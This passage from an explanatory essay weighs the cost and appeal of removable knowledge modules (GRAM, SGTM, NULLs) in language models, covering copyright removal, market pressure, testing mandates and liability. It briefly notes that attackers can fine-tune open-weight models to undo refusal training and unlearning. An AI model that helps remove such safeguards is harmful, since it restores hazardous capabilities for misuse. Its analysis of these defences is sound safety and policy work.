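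Poor labels would favour GRAM or SGTM here. Shilov and colleagues cite a hazardous-biology filter that would discard over 8% of the training data, although most of the documents it flagged were harmless. A modular design can send those documents to the removable part, so the private version still learns from them and only the public one loses them. Developers also can't correct what the filter missed once the weights are published. They probably have the most reason to choose modules over adapters in this case, although the experiments with missing labels used models with fewer than a billion parameters.

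Removal requests are another source of demand for modularity. Ghosal and colleagues designed NULLs partly because developers may have a legal duty to remove copyrighted, personal or regulated material after training. For example, a newspaper might ask a developer to remove an investigative article. The model should lose details that appeared only in that article, such as the names of whistleblowers, but keep what it learned elsewhere about environmental law. Filtering can't help because the request arrives after training, retraining for each request would be far too expensive, and ordinary unlearning also damages the shared knowledge. NULLs therefore face less competition than the designs for dangerous knowledge.

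The developer still has to predict what people will ask it to remove. A copyright claim may cover everything by one publisher, while a privacy request may concern a single document, and Ghosal and colleagues have no solution for requests that don't match the sources chosen before training. A company could instead block the model from reproducing the article and leave it out of the next model's training data. Few developers will need anything more if courts accept that, but the ability to remove one source becomes very valuable if courts require removal from models already in use.

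NULLs might also offset some of its cost by letting developers estimate what each source contributed. They can do this by running the model with and without that source's neurons. Ghosal and colleagues suggest using such comparisons to find data that adds little. The estimates could conceivably also help to set payments to publishers, though nobody has yet shown that they are reliable.

### How much tax a market will bear

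In *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023), AI researcher Beren Millidge disputed the common assumption that any safety tax is fatal because developers will refuse to accept it or will lose to rivals who do. He first argued that a restriction can make a product more valuable. A raw language model can produce a huge range of text but is nearly useless for most work. Training it to follow instructions narrows that range, and customers prefer the result. Someone who replied to him added that a robot or a driverless car is worth almost nothing if it causes more damage than it saves.

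Millidge also argued that nobody would pay for some of the abilities that worry safety researchers, such as planning billions of years ahead, so removing them costs developers almost nothing. Another reply objected that longer planning is valuable at every step from minutes to years, so developers could keep extending it past the point where it was safe. Dangerous knowledge raises a similar problem. Few legitimate customers need instructions for making a virus more infectious, but virologists need nearly all the knowledge that leads up to them. The tax depends on how much the developer removes, and leaving a wide safety margin will lose it some legitimate customers.

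His third argument has held up less well. Millidge thought a small tax would hurt developers only in a perfectly efficient market, and he expected the AI race to settle into a slow oligopoly of cautious technology companies. One commenter warned that the nuclear arms race had taken more than half a century to settle down. A few companies still lead in AI, but they compete hard. OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders went through two generations of specialised models in roughly its first three months.

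Another reply is that extra steps are hard to get right even for a developer with no competitors. To build a modular system, a monopoly would still have to label its data, add the masks and check that deletion worked. One commenter, however, thought developers might accept the inefficiency of modular systems, because people can check the parts separately and because a small accident could provoke a public reaction that hurts the whole industry. The risk of such a reaction is a reason for self-interested companies to spend money on safety, but they could spend it on classifiers instead of modules.

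### What could change the price

Millidge's last argument was that governments can impose the tax on every developer, as they do in nuclear power. A commenter asked what standard such a rule would set and which safety work it would require. One answer is to require tests, which can set the result a model must achieve and leave the method to the developer. In his statement, Amodei supported mandatory pre-release tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. He thought the tests would have to be global to work, which means China would have to take part.

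A developer whose model fails testing can either remove the knowledge or not release the model, and a 5% increase in compute seems small compared with not releasing it. But the effect on modular designs depends on what the testers do. If they question a model with its classifiers running, a model with good classifiers can pass without modules. If they fine-tune an open-weight model on dangerous material, as an attacker could, refusal training and ordinary unlearning will often fail, while filtering, keeping adapters private and deleting modules have a better chance.

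Liability for damage could have a similar effect through insurance and lawsuits. Suppose a disaster would cost a developer $10 billion, and a removable module would reduce its probability from 1% to 0.5%. The module would then be worth

$$(0.01 - 0.005) \times \$10 \text{ billion} = \$50 \text{ million}$$

to the developer, twice the compute cost in the earlier example. To act on this, the developer would need to know how much the module reduced the risk beyond what its classifiers already did. The existing experiments mostly measure how well a model predicts text, so they can't supply that number. The law would also have to make the developer pay for harm that someone else caused with its model.

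An agreement between developers would remove the fear that rivals could skip the safeguard and win customers, which would help most with expensive measures. If the extra compute for SGTM sets a developer back by about two weeks of progress, fear of rivals is probably not the main reason to avoid it. An agreement also would not make SGTM simpler to build or adapters less appealing.

Adoption also depends on whether a developer is willing to delay a release. Anthropic chose to release Fable 5 with a very broad classifier rather than hold it back for weeks or months. A company prepared to wait that long could also accept the delay of about two weeks from SGTM's extra compute. But if it had already trained the model, it would have to repeat pretraining to add GRAM or SGTM, whereas it could improve its classifiers without changing the model.
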